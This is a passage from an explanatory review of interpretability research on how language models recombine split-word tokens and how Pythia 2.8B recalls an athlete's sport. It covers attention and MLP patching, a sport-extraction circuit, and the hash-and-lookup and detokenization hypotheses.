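$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{r_{\text{split}} \cdot r_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert r_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert r_{\text{whole}} \rVert}$$

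A canonicity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Canonicity can vary greatly depending on where the word is split. "Shown" scores 0.96 when split as "sh|own" but 0.29 when split as "show|n". After "show|n", the model's most likely continuation is "ights", as if the "n" were the start of "nights".

The model is also more likely to predict the same next token for a split word as for the intact word when the split has a higher canonicity score. Among the fifth of splits with the highest scores (0.97 on average), the most likely next token was the same 78% of the time. Among the lowest fifth (0.65 on average), it was the same 24% of the time.

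Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that the model reassembles well with splits that it reassembles badly. One such pair is "po|or" and "err|or". Both end in "or", so the last position starts from the same row of the token-embedding table, and any difference between the two runs has to arrive through attention. The researchers copied the output of attention at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) from the "po|or" run into the "err|or" run. They then measured how far the vector had moved towards the one for "poor":

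$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Here each $c$ is a similarity to the intact word from the successful run. It averaged 0.44 for the failed split, 0.91 for the successful one and 0.69 after patching, so this one vector closed 53% of the gap. Copying in the attention output of an unrelated word closed 8%. The patch also raised the share of cases in which the model's most likely next token matched its prediction for the intact word, from 3.5% to 27.6%.

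"fo|lder" and "fo|od" share their first token but not their last, so attention brings nearly the same information to the last position in both runs. Copying attention's layer-1 output between runs closed just 1% of the gap, while copying the layer-1 MLP's output closed slightly more than half. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal specific to the earlier token and the MLP combines it with the token already there.

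The MLP result is a little less conclusive than the attention result, because an MLP's output would differ between "lder" and "od" even if it ignored "fo". The patch alone therefore can't prove that the MLP combines "fo" with the last token, but the timing makes this more likely. An MLP that responded only to the last token could contribute before attention read the earlier one. In all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the MLPs' contribution peaked while attention was reading the earlier token or just afterwards, and never before.

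The same attention patch had much less effect on ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat", closing 6.2% of a comparable gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. Early attention reads the previous token in both cases, but what it reads has about eight times as much effect when the two tokens belong to one word.

### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter next split words into as many as six tokens, using pairs that differed only in the first token. They patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for words of two tokens, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. Going from two tokens to three therefore takes about three more layers, and going from three to six takes about one more.

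These layers are much earlier than layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues could best read split words in the same model. The embedding-table test is stricter because it requires the vector to already resemble the whole word's embedding, while patching requires only that the vector contain enough information for the remaining layers to complete the word's representation.

The distance between tokens matters as well as the length of the word. In three-token words where only the middle token differed, the 80% point came at layer 3 instead of layer 5. This suggests information from the first token travels partly through the tokens in between.

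To check this, Busigin and Pinter used pairs such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". The vectors at "ic" and "ipa" start out the same in both words, so any later difference between them must come from information about the first token. When they replaced the middle vectors of a successful run with those from its failed partner, canonicity at the last token fell. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each position, as it would if the signal passed from one token to the next.

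Replacing all the middle vectors together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. These losses are larger than they sound, because the similarity wouldn't fall to zero even if the model built a different word. But they are still only partial, which means that a good part of the signal reaches the last token directly. In five-token words, replacing all the middle vectors together did 1.6 times as much damage as replacing each one separately did in total, so when only one is replaced, the others partly make up for its loss.

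### Why some models take longer

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models, from eight families, but over very different depths. Of the design features that Busigin and Pinter compared, only positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens, lined up with the difference. GPT-2 and similar models learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their match depends on how far apart the tokens are. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance.

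| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The table gives the first layer at which patching the last position closes 80% of the gap. For two-token words, Busigin and Pinter summarise this as taking 1 to 5 layers in models whose attention can use relative distance and 5 to 10 in models with learned absolute positions. Size, width, depth, tokenizer and training data don't divide the models in the same way. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus but fall into different groups.

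The proposed explanation is that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token in one step, while a head with absolute positions first has to work out which tokens are adjacent. Busigin and Pinter say they haven't tested this. Comparing twelve existing models can show only a correlation, and a proper test would train models that differ only in their positional encoding. Positional encoding also can't explain every difference in timing. All three models that Yang and colleagues studied use rotary encoding, but Gemma 2 9B recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered most in its middle and late layers.

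Llama 2 and Pythia 6.9B combine the pieces of even four-token words within the first 10–20% of their layers, the range claimed for multi-token embeddings. OPT 1.3B needs 11 of its 24 layers for a four-token word. If names behave like split words, the 10–20% figure applies only to some architectures.

### What GPT-2's weights show

GPT-2's separate position vectors allowed Kamoda and colleagues to study its first attention layer without running the model at all. The input at position $i$ is the token's embedding $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, and attention scores each earlier position $j$ by multiplying the two inputs through a matrix $W$. For one head, the score expands into six terms:

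$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^{\top} + b\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

The $\sigma$s come from the model's rescaling step, and $b$ is a constant vector for the head. Apart from the rescaling, the first term depends only on which two tokens are involved, so the researchers could calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary.

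For the token "iens", head 7 of the smallest GPT-2 ranks " sap" highest out of 50,257 tokens, as in "sapiens", and "Al" second, as in "Aliens". For the name " Jackson", its top four include " Michael", " Peter" and " Jesse". Kamoda and colleagues compared these rankings with how often pairs of tokens occur together in a large collection of web text. Head 7 scored 0.88 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Other heads scored as low as 0.29. Head 1, which scored 0.40, mostly ranks copies of the current token highest, and these are of little use for assembling a word.

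Of the two terms that depend only on position, one rises steadily with position and the other oscillates. Together they concentrate attention on the last few tokens. Head 7's attention followed this pattern on real text.

An attention head that prefers nearby tokens, especially those that often come before the current one, is well suited to gathering "Michael" at " Jackson". The weights alone don't establish whether the resulting vector represents the man. The first layer may also contribute only a little. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the last position after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap for two-token words. Kamoda and colleagues also note that a single-token word needs no reassembly, so something should switch the gathering off, but they didn't find what does.

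### Predicting success from early layers

Since the model combines the pieces in its early layers, the vectors there should show whether the combining is working. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a simple linear probe. They subtracted the average early-layer vector of the fifth of splits with the lowest canonicity from that of the fifth with the highest, then scored other words along the resulting direction. At layer 2 of Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. With shuffled labels, it fell to about 0.5. Leaving out the middle three-fifths of the splits made the task easier, so the probe would probably do worse on an ordinary mix of words.

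The direction learned from isolated words also worked on different words in real sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91 at layer 2. It worked less well in deeper layers, although a probe trained on words in sentences stayed accurate there. This is consistent with the last position first representing the word by itself and then adding information from the surrounding text.

### Does the model retrieve a word or compute it?

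The studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a word from a lexicon stored in its weights, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it continuously transforms the signal from attention and the local token into the word's vector.

In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested how well a word's vector can be approximated by adding the vectors of its parts. They ran the two halves of each word through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They used 2,745 words to learn the rotation that best aligned these sums with the vectors of the intact words, then tested it on 687 others. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums identified many of the intact words at every layer. In Llama 3, they identified the intact words only moderately well at the embedding layer and very poorly after it.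 However, when Llama 3 processed both halves together, the sums aligned well with the intact words' vectors in its middle layers.

Peng and colleagues take this as a possible sign that Llama 3 relies more on memorised words. It may equally mean that Llama 3's layers compute the word from both tokens and can't do so when the tokens arrive separately. A sum that lines up with the right word also doesn't show that the model computes the word by adding. But in all six models, sums worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots such as "progress", which favours composition. They tested only English words split into two tokens.

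The disagreement is partly one of degree. An MLP's output, leaving aside a constant, is a sum over its neurons,

$$m = \sum_k a_k v_k$$

where $a_k$ is how active neuron $k$ is and $v_k$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the stream. If a few neurons respond to "sapiens" and to little else, and their vectors add up to the word, it is natural to call this retrieval. If hundreds of neurons respond to common patterns of letters or meaning, and the word emerges only from their total, "transformation" is the better description.

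The separation of words from nonwords, and the words that Patchscopes never recovers, suggest that models have some kind of store of words. The wide range of canonicity scores looks more like gradual computation, although an average over many words can look gradual even when each word either succeeds or fails outright. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors can combine to form a word and that a model may retrieve the same word at more than one layer, which brings their view close to gradual computation. The earlier finding of Gurnee and colleagues that single neurons respond to several unrelated phrases also brings the two views closer, since any stored words must then share neurons.

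### Words without a single token

By the canonicity measure, a split word fails if its vector differs from the intact word's, even if later layers could use that vector just as well. The measure also needs an intact version of each word, so Busigin and Pinter couldn't apply it to the rare words, technical terms and proper names for which they note reassembly arguably matters most. They leave open whether the same two steps produce the vectors for these. Finding out would take a different reference vector or a test of the model's behaviour, such as whether it can name the sport that Michael Jordan played.

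## How does a model get from an athlete's name to their sport?

Researchers at Google DeepMind traced how Pythia 2.8B recalls an athlete's sport by disabling parts of the model and checking whether it still gave the right answer. They narrowed the behaviour down to a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task while the rest of the model contributes only its average output.

### The athletes and the prompt

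Every prompt began with the line "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a second line of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The worked example in the first line improved the model's performance significantly. Without it, Pythia put a good deal of probability on "his" or "her" as the next word. The researchers chose golf because it favours none of the three possible answers. They suspect that the example only makes the model more likely to output a sport, without changing how it recalls which one, but they never varied the example.

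Athletes suited the study because many of them play each sport. "Baseball", "basketball" and "football" (here always American football) are also single tokens, so the model answers in one prediction. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could competently name the sport for a large number of athletes.

The researchers began with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This threshold removes many lucky guesses, but not confident ones. Nanda and colleagues suspect that Pythia partly relies on a name's cultural origin and on name tokens it associates with a famous athlete. If it assigned football to everyone called Manning, for example, the filter would keep only the Mannings who play football, and the model would appear to recall each one's sport when it was only using the surname.

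The filter also sets the full model's accuracy at 100%, so the study's other accuracy figures give the share of these confident, correct answers that stay correct after each simplification. They don't cover athletes whose sport the model predicts with less confidence.

### The circuit in outline

Google DeepMind divides the circuit into three steps, which apply one after another to the tokens of the name:

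$$\text{sport} = \text{extract}\big(\text{lookup}\big(\text{concatenate}(t_1, \dots, t_n)\big)\big)$$

Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 (layers and heads are numbered from 0) do the concatenation, bringing the name's tokens together at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then perform the lookup at that position. They produce the multi-token embedding, a vector from which the sport can be read linearly. Attention heads in the middle and late layers extract the sport and carry it to "of", where the model predicts the answer. The most important of these heads is L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16).

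The researchers found these steps in reverse order, starting from the output. The evidence is also easier to follow in that order, because they used a probe from the extraction step to measure the other two.

### Which heads deliver the sport

The researchers used path patching at the final position, "of", to find the components that contribute directly to the answer. They took each attention head and MLP layer in turn and replaced its output with the one from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. The replacement changed only the input to the final step, which turns the vector into word scores. They then measured how much the logit difference changed.

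Relatively few components, including several attention heads, had a meaningful effect. Because the patch followed only the direct path, these heads must themselves raise the score of the correct sport or lower the scores of the others. A head's output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to, so the sport must already have been linearly readable from those vectors.

The six heads with the largest effects attended mostly to the last token of the name. Otherwise they tended to attend to the start-of-text marker or the line break, where heads attend when they have no information to move. Some heads also attended to " plays" and " sport". Some heads were useful for only part of the data. L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some of the baseball players.

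The researchers next traced what these heads read at the end of the name, again patching one path at a time. L16H20 attends from "of" to the name's last token and writes the sport directly into the vector that produces the answer. It also acts at the name's last token, where it typically attends to its own position and writes the sport back into the residual stream. The other five heads get much of their effect from reading this second output. L16H20 mainly reads what the earlier MLP layers have written at the same position.

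The researchers therefore simplified the model by replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a three-sport probe built from L16H20's weights. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, with about 30 athletes misclassified. At least some of these errors occur because the probe always reads the final token of the name, while for some athletes L16H20 attends to an earlier one, such as the second-to-last. The researchers conjecture that the model has sometimes identified an athlete after four tokens of a five-token name, and looks up the sport there.

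The 98% figure is accuracy on a choice among three sports, and it doesn't capture everything the discarded layers do. The probe subtracts the average vector, which removes whatever the athletes have in common, including anything that makes the model name a sport at all. The figure also doesn't measure the model's confidence. The researchers chose accuracy over loss for that reason, since they expected the later heads mostly to amplify L16H20's output.

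The study also does not establish that L16H20 specialises in sport. Attention heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific data set, according to a 2026 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. The athlete prompts are a very specific data set, since they differ only in the name.

### How early the sport becomes readable

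The same probe also works on earlier layers. It picked the right sport for about 90% of athletes when applied to the last token of the name after layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by around layer 8. The researchers centred the vectors at each layer before probing, which is equivalent to replacing everything the layers between the probe and layer 16 would add with its average. The probe therefore reached about 90% accuracy at layer 6 without any athlete-specific contribution from those later layers.

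Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, so the end of layer 6 is 22% of the way through. That is slightly beyond the first 10–20% in which Nanda and colleagues say multi-token embeddings largely form. They write that they could have ended the lookup at almost any layer from 4 to 15, because the simplified circuit improved fairly continuously as they added layers. The improvement began to slow at around layer 5.

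They then tested what the lookup needs as input. The probe was only a little less accurate on prompts that contained the name alone, so the lookup can work largely without the text before the name. If the early heads have already gathered the name's tokens, later heads should have little to add, and most of them don't attend particularly to the earlier name tokens. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly, but ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 had what the researchers call a catastrophic effect.

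With both simplifications in place, the model after layer 1 is a stack of MLP layers, each adding something to a single vector. This stack gave the right sport for 85% of athletes after layer 6, and for 94% after layer 15. Recalling the sport mostly doesn't depend on attention in those layers, though attention could be moving information between tokens for other purposes.

The difference between 85% and 94% complicates the claim that the lookup is mostly complete by layer 6. Google DeepMind believes that the later MLP layers boost a sport signal that is already there. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 have large effects on what L16H20 reads, which fits that view. But multiplying all three sport scores by the same amount would never change which was highest, and about 135 more athletes ended up with the right sport. The later layers must either add information about those athletes or strengthen the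 correct signal relative to the noise around it, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone.

### Gathering the name in two layers

The remaining question was what layers 0 and 1 pass to the lookup. Because attention and the MLP run in parallel in Pythia, the MLP in layer 0 always gives the same output for the same token. A second token-embedding table, computed once for the whole vocabulary, could therefore replace this MLP without changing the model's behavior.

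The MLP in layer 1 could combine two tokens, but it mattered little for this task. Replacing its output with the average reduced accuracy from 85% to 81% after layer 6 and from 94% to 90% after layer 15. Google DeepMind found that this MLP seems to affect where the attribute-extracting heads attend. It may help them detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and therefore whether to extract a sport, but have little influence on which sport they extract.

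Without that MLP, layers 0 and 1 only embed the tokens and move the embeddings between positions. For names of two tokens, the researchers simplified them further by freezing the attention patterns, so that each head always took the same proportion from the first name. Attention with fixed weights is a linear map, and the vector that enters layer 2 becomes a sum:

$$x = \underbrace{e_L + m_L}_{\text{from the surname}} + \underbrace{A_0\, e_F + A_1\,(e_F + m_F)}_{\text{from the first name}} + c$$

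Here $e_F$ and $e_L$ are the embeddings of the first name and surname, and $m_F$ and $m_L$ are their rows in the second table, which replaces the layer-0 MLP. The matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$ describe what the frozen heads of layers 0 and 1 do to a first name, and $c$ is a constant from the start-of-text marker.

Each bracketed part depends on only one token. Layers 0 and 1 therefore reduce to two lookup tables, one for first names and one for surnames, whose entries the model adds together. Freezing the attention patterns made little further difference to accuracy. The circuit with these two tables followed by MLP layers 2 to 6 gave the right sport for 86% of athletes with two-token names.

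| What still depends on the athlete | Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full model, with no probe | – | 100%, because of the filter |
| All layers before layer 16 | Just before layer 16 | 98% |
| Layers 0 to 6 | After layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name alone; attention in layers 0 and 1 only | After layer 6 | 85% |
| The same | After layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, without the layer-1 MLP | After layer 6 | 81% |
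| The same, without the layer-1 MLP | After layer 15 | 90% |
| Two tables and MLP layers 2 to 6 (two-token names) | After layer 6 | 86% |

The last row covers a different set of athletes, so its figure isn't an improvement on the 81%. All of the figures also depend on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* makes this point about another well-known circuit, which predicts a person's name. That circuit's score depends on whether researchers ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, because ablating whole heads leaves some connections that aren't part of the circuit.

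The two tables write to separate parts of the residual stream, so "Duncan" gives different vectors as a first name and as a surname. Google DeepMind describes the step as concatenation because the sum keeps both tokens and their order in compressed form.

The researchers suspect that a similar sum would work for names of three or more tokens, but they didn't test this. Busigin and Pinter's results on split words suggest longer names could be harder to simplify, since some of the signal may travel through the tokens in between.

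Gathering and lookup also overlap a little, since some token embeddings already contain partial information about the sport. The researchers claim only that most of the accuracy beyond what this information provides appears after the model has combined the tokens.

### Why adding the names isn't enough

The vector that enters layer 2 identifies a two-token name completely, yet a linear probe can't reliably read the sport from it. The difficulty is the same as with Adam Driver and Will Smith: leaving out the constant, a basketball score must have the form

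$$s(\text{first}, \text{last}) = f(\text{first}) + g(\text{last})$$

Suppose that a score above 3.5 means "plays basketball", and that the probe gives 1 to Michael, 2 to Tim, 3 to Jordan and 2 to Duncan. The four possible names then score as follows:

| | Jordan (3) | Duncan (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Michael (1)** | 4 | 3 |
| **Tim (2)** | 5 | 4 |

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, each score 4 and pass, but the invented Tim Jordan also passes, with 5. Lowering Tim to 0 would bring Tim Jordan down to 3, which fails, but Tim Duncan would drop to 2 and fail too. Giving Michael and Duncan 3 each and Tim and Jordan 1 each keeps both real players at 4 and lowers Tim Jordan to 2, but Michael Duncan then passes with 6.

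No choice of numbers avoids the problem, because the totals must match:

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both real players pass the threshold, at least one of the invented names must pass it too.

The errors multiply as the model learns more players. A hundred basketball players with no first names or surnames in common form 4,950 pairs. Swapping surnames within each pair produces two invented names, or 9,900 in all. An additive score that recognises all 100 players must also accept at least one invented name from each pair, which makes at least 4,950 errors.

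Misclassifying a swapped name doesn't affect a model's accuracy if nobody has that name, but it does if the name belongs to a real athlete in another sport. Suppose Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan were both baseball players. The basketball score minus the baseball score is also additive. To classify all four athletes correctly, this difference would have to be positive for the two basketball players and negative for the two baseball players. The equation makes that impossible, so an additive model would get at least one of the four wrong.

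Addition can still work for some athletes, since a distinctive surname can be enough to identify the sport. This is presumably part of why a probe trained on the summed tokens did better than guessing. For other athletes, the model has to respond to the combination of tokens, which requires a non-linear operation.

A single bend is enough in principle. Let $M$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $J$ be the same for the surname Jordan. A neuron that computes

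$$\max(0,\; M + J - 1)$$

outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three names. A second neuron can do the same for Tim Duncan, and if both write to the "plays basketball" direction, the model gets all four names right. Pythia's lookup is not this tidy, but the example shows what the neurons contribute that a sum can't. With attention averaged out from layer 2 onwards, the MLP neurons are almost the only non-linear components left. There is no doubt that MLPs are capable of storing such tables, since Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, construct MLPs that hold chosen facts instead of searching for facts in trained ones.

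Google DeepMind also measured how far the vectors depart from this additive pattern. The researchers took two known athletes, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and compared the midpoint of their vectors with the midpoint after swapping surnames to get Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. They divided the distance between these midpoints by the distance they got when they used arbitrary unknown names instead of the swapped ones. The result is 0 if the vectors are additive, and close to 1 if the swapped names are no more related to the two athletes than other unknown names are. It was 0 by construction at the start of layer 2, about 0.3 after that layer and about 0.5 after layer 6. So the vector still has much of the structure of a sum when the lookup is mostly done. This is expected in a residual stream, because the layers add the athlete's attributes to the information about the name tokens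 without deleting it.

### How far the result extends

Google DeepMind chose one narrow task to understand a single case in depth, and only conjectures that other kinds of fact work similarly. Using just three sports makes the case unusually easy. Many athletes share each sport, so one direction in the residual stream works for all of them, and a random guess is right a third of the time. An athlete's birthplace or draft year has far more possible values, many of them shared by only a few people. The vector might contain such facts in equally readable form, but we can't infer that from a success rate for sports.

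Some details of the circuit also depend on Pythia's design. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, each MLP reads the residual stream after attention in the same layer has written to it. The first MLP can therefore respond to two tokens at once, so a second embedding table can't replace it. Such models might begin the lookup while still combining the name's tokens. Busigin and Pinter's results for split words in Llama 2 are some evidence for this, since attention and the MLP both had large effects within layer 1.

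The broad sequence has more support than the details. Nanda and colleagues say their circuit mostly confirms Geva and colleagues' picture of GPT-2 and GPT-J, in which early MLPs enrich the last token of a name and later attention heads extract the fact. They describe their work as a refinement of that picture rather than a substantially new advance. The Bau Lab slides of 2026 also state that models "seem to" write the meaning of a multi-token chunk at its last token, but that statement doesn't address whether five MLP layers put it there or whether attributes are linearly readable.

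There is some reason to expect similar circuits in Pythia models of other sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found them consistent across both training and model size. However, Pythia 2.8B is among the smallest models that can recall athletes' sports, so testing the effect of scale on this task would require larger models.

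The original analysis is easier to repeat than it was in 2023 because AutoCircuit, an open-source library for studying circuits, now includes code for the athlete circuit. To help reproduce the probing results, it also includes a version that drops the extraction heads and extends the MLP stack to the final layer. The circuit code supports only a version of Pythia 2.8B trained on deduplicated text, so it doesn't extend the finding to a new family of models. In a later review of the project, Nanda called it one of the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admitted he is biased. He also said he had seen little work build on it beyond "a few scattered examples".

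## Is a fact looked up by one neuron or by many layers together?

In Pythia 2.8B, layers 2 to 6 map a combined name to a sport, using about 50,000 MLP neurons. Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses about how these neurons divide the work. Under single-step detokenization, each neuron recognises certain names directly from their tokens and adds the associated facts, so one layer could in theory be enough. Under hash and lookup, the earlier of these layers scramble the name, and the later ones match the scrambled version to facts. The researchers stated both hypotheses more strongly than they believed them, so that experiments could contradict their predictions.

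### Neurons as AND gates

The simplest gate is the neuron from the earlier example, $\max(0,\, M + J - 1)$, which is active only for Michael Jordan. Pythia's neurons use a smoother curve called a GELU, which is close enough to work as a gate. A model with one such neuron for each athlete would be easy to understand but wasteful, since Pythia would need 1,500 neurons just for the athletes in the study.

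Single-step detokenization therefore allows athletes to share neurons. Let $T$ be 1 if the first name is Tim, let $D$ be 1 if the surname is Duncan, and let both be 0 otherwise. A neuron that serves both basketball players could compute

$$\max(0,\; M + T + J + D - 1)$$

This gives 1 for Michael Jordan, 1 for Tim Duncan and 0 for Michael Smith. But it also gives 1 for Tim Jordan, because $T$ and $J$ add up to 2 just as $M$ and $J$ do. The neuron adds up its inputs before it applies the curve, so it gives the same output for the real names and the swapped ones. In effect, it tests for "Michael or Tim" together with "Jordan or Duncan".

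The shared neuron also adds both men's facts whenever it fires, so Tim Duncan's team ends up in Michael Jordan's vector. Under the hypothesis, this noise stays small because each athlete has many neurons and each neuron is shared by a different group. Suppose 20 neurons fire for Michael Jordan. All 20 add his facts, but only the one he shares with Duncan adds Duncan's team. For Tim Jordan, only the few neurons whose groups include both a Tim and a Jordan fire, so no set of facts builds up.

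### Scrambling the name first

A hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs don't get similar outputs. Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the first few MLP layers give each name a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, even names that share a token with it. Later layers connect these vectors to facts.

The benefit is easiest to see in a neuron for a whole sport. The simplest way to build one is to set its input weights to the sum of the vectors of everyone who plays that sport. Suppose that Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan have perpendicular vectors $m$, $t$, $j$ and $d$, each of length 1. Without hashing, a neuron for the two basketball players has weights $w = (m + j) + (t + d)$, and

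$$w \cdot (m + j) = 2, \qquad w \cdot (t + j) = 2$$

so the invented Tim Jordan scores as high as Michael Jordan. If each full name has its own perpendicular vector $h$, the weights become $w = h_{\text{MJ}} + h_{\text{TD}}$, and

$$w \cdot h_{\text{MJ}} = 1, \qquad w \cdot h_{\text{TJ}} = 0$$

Real hashes would be only nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in Pythia's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{2560} \approx \pm 0.02$. In a neuron that sums the vectors of 500 players, these overlaps add up to noise of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.44$, compared with a signal of 1 from a player's own vector. One such neuron would sort athletes well but not perfectly, so the model would need several.

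The strong versions of the two hypotheses differ in what they predict:

| | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Do the MLP layers build on one another? | No | Yes |
| Which neurons supply different facts about one person? | The same ones | Possibly different ones |
| Do the first few layers respond differently to known names? | Yes | No |
| When does the sport become readable? | Gradually, as each layer adds its share | Only once the lookup layers begin |

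The prediction about known names follows because scrambling doesn't require knowing which people exist. Even an MLP with random weights should do it fairly well.

### How the layers depend on one another

To test whether the layers work in parallel, the researchers replaced what the earlier layer in each pair of MLP layers passes to the later one with its average. They left the earlier layer's direct contribution to the attribute-extracting heads unchanged. Performance fell significantly, especially when the earlier layer was layer 2. Loss changed much more than accuracy.

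This result rules out only the simplest form of single-step detokenization. Layer 2 might perform a fixed operation, such as doubling the surname's part of the vector, and the later neurons might be tuned to the doubled input. Cutting the path would then disrupt those neurons even if layer 2 had computed nothing about the athlete.

The researchers next tested nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia gets right, including the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year he played in the Olympics (1992). They ablated each neuron in layers 2 to 6 at the " Jordan" position, one at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each correct answer changed. If the same gates supply every fact, a neuron that matters for one fact should matter for the others too.

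The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the two years, for which the researchers had no good explanation. Scatter plots showed no relation that the correlation coefficients might have missed. If gates for Michael Jordan exist, each must therefore supply only some of his facts. The evidence comes from a single athlete, and other neurons may have compensated for the missing one, but the simple form of the hypothesis doesn't allow for such compensation.

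Neither experiment shows directly where the AND takes place. For that, Google DeepMind used a measure it calls the non-linear excess. For a neuron with average activation $\bar a$ on a group of names, it is

$$\bar a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - \bar a(\text{other, Jordan}) - \bar a(\text{Michael, other}) + \bar a(\text{other, other})$$

where "other" stands for any of about 100 other first names or surnames. The final average therefore covers about 10,000 names, most of which belong to no one in the dataset.

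| What the neuron computes | Michael Jordan | Other + Jordan | Michael + other | Other + other | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A neuron can have a positive excess after its GELU without performing the AND itself, because an earlier neuron may have done so and passed on the result. In that case, the excess would already be positive before the GELU, so the researchers counted only its increase across the GELU. They weighted each neuron's increase by how strongly the neuron feeds L16H20, the main head that extracts the sport, and added up the results. Single-step detokenization implies that this total should account for nearly all of the excess that reaches the head, but for the median athlete it accounted for about 23%.

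The rest presumably comes from neurons that amplify or recombine ANDs from earlier layers. The researchers say they don't want to rely too heavily on the calculation, because it depends on several judgement calls, such as leaving out neurons whose excess fell across the GELU. They tried other choices and never got close to 100%. They considered this result, the nine facts and the ablated paths together strong enough evidence to call single-step detokenization clearly false.

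### Does the name get scrambled?

A linear probe's accuracy at predicting the sport for held-out names rose fairly smoothly through all the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Under pure hashing, the hashing layers would produce no trace of the sport, so the probe shouldn't improve until the lookup began. It could still score 50% in those layers, because a probe on the summed tokens is already right 50% of the time and the tokens stay in the residual stream. The steady improvement before layer 5 therefore contradicts pure hashing, though the larger step suggests that layer 5 specialises in lookup to some extent.

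The researchers also combined every single-token first name in the dataset with every single-token surname, and compared the MLP output vectors for real athletes' names with those for the other combinations. The vectors were longer for the real athletes. Both groups draw on the same tokens, so familiar tokens alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The gap in length appeared even in layer 1, whose MLP has little effect on which sport the model names. These layers must already respond to combinations that were common in the training data, which a pure hash would not do.

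One test did support hashing. The researchers measured additive structure as before, by comparing two real athletes with the names made by swapping their surnames, but in each MLP layer's output instead of the residual stream. A ratio of 0 again means the additive pattern is intact, and 1 means it is gone. Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, with layer 2 a little lower. Any non-linear function breaks the pattern to some degree, so the researchers repeated the test after randomly shuffling the MLPs' weights. The ratio then fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, so training has apparently made these layers better at separating names that share tokens. Swapping surnames between unknown people gave similar results, as expected of a general scrambling step.

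Google DeepMind concludes that a weaker version of hash and lookup may be partly right. In this version, the early layers mostly scramble the name but also add some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. The researchers say their evidence broadly supports this version, but that it is extremely hard to falsify. Almost any mixture of scrambling and recall would fit it, so the evidence is only weak support.

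### The baseball neuron

No single neuron or layer carries out the lookup, but neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) stands out. It tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes, separating the two groups with an AUROC of 0.893. It acts through attention head L16H20 to raise the score for "baseball" and lower the score for "football". Ablating it also increases the model's loss on baseball players, as the earlier comparison of ablation methods showed.

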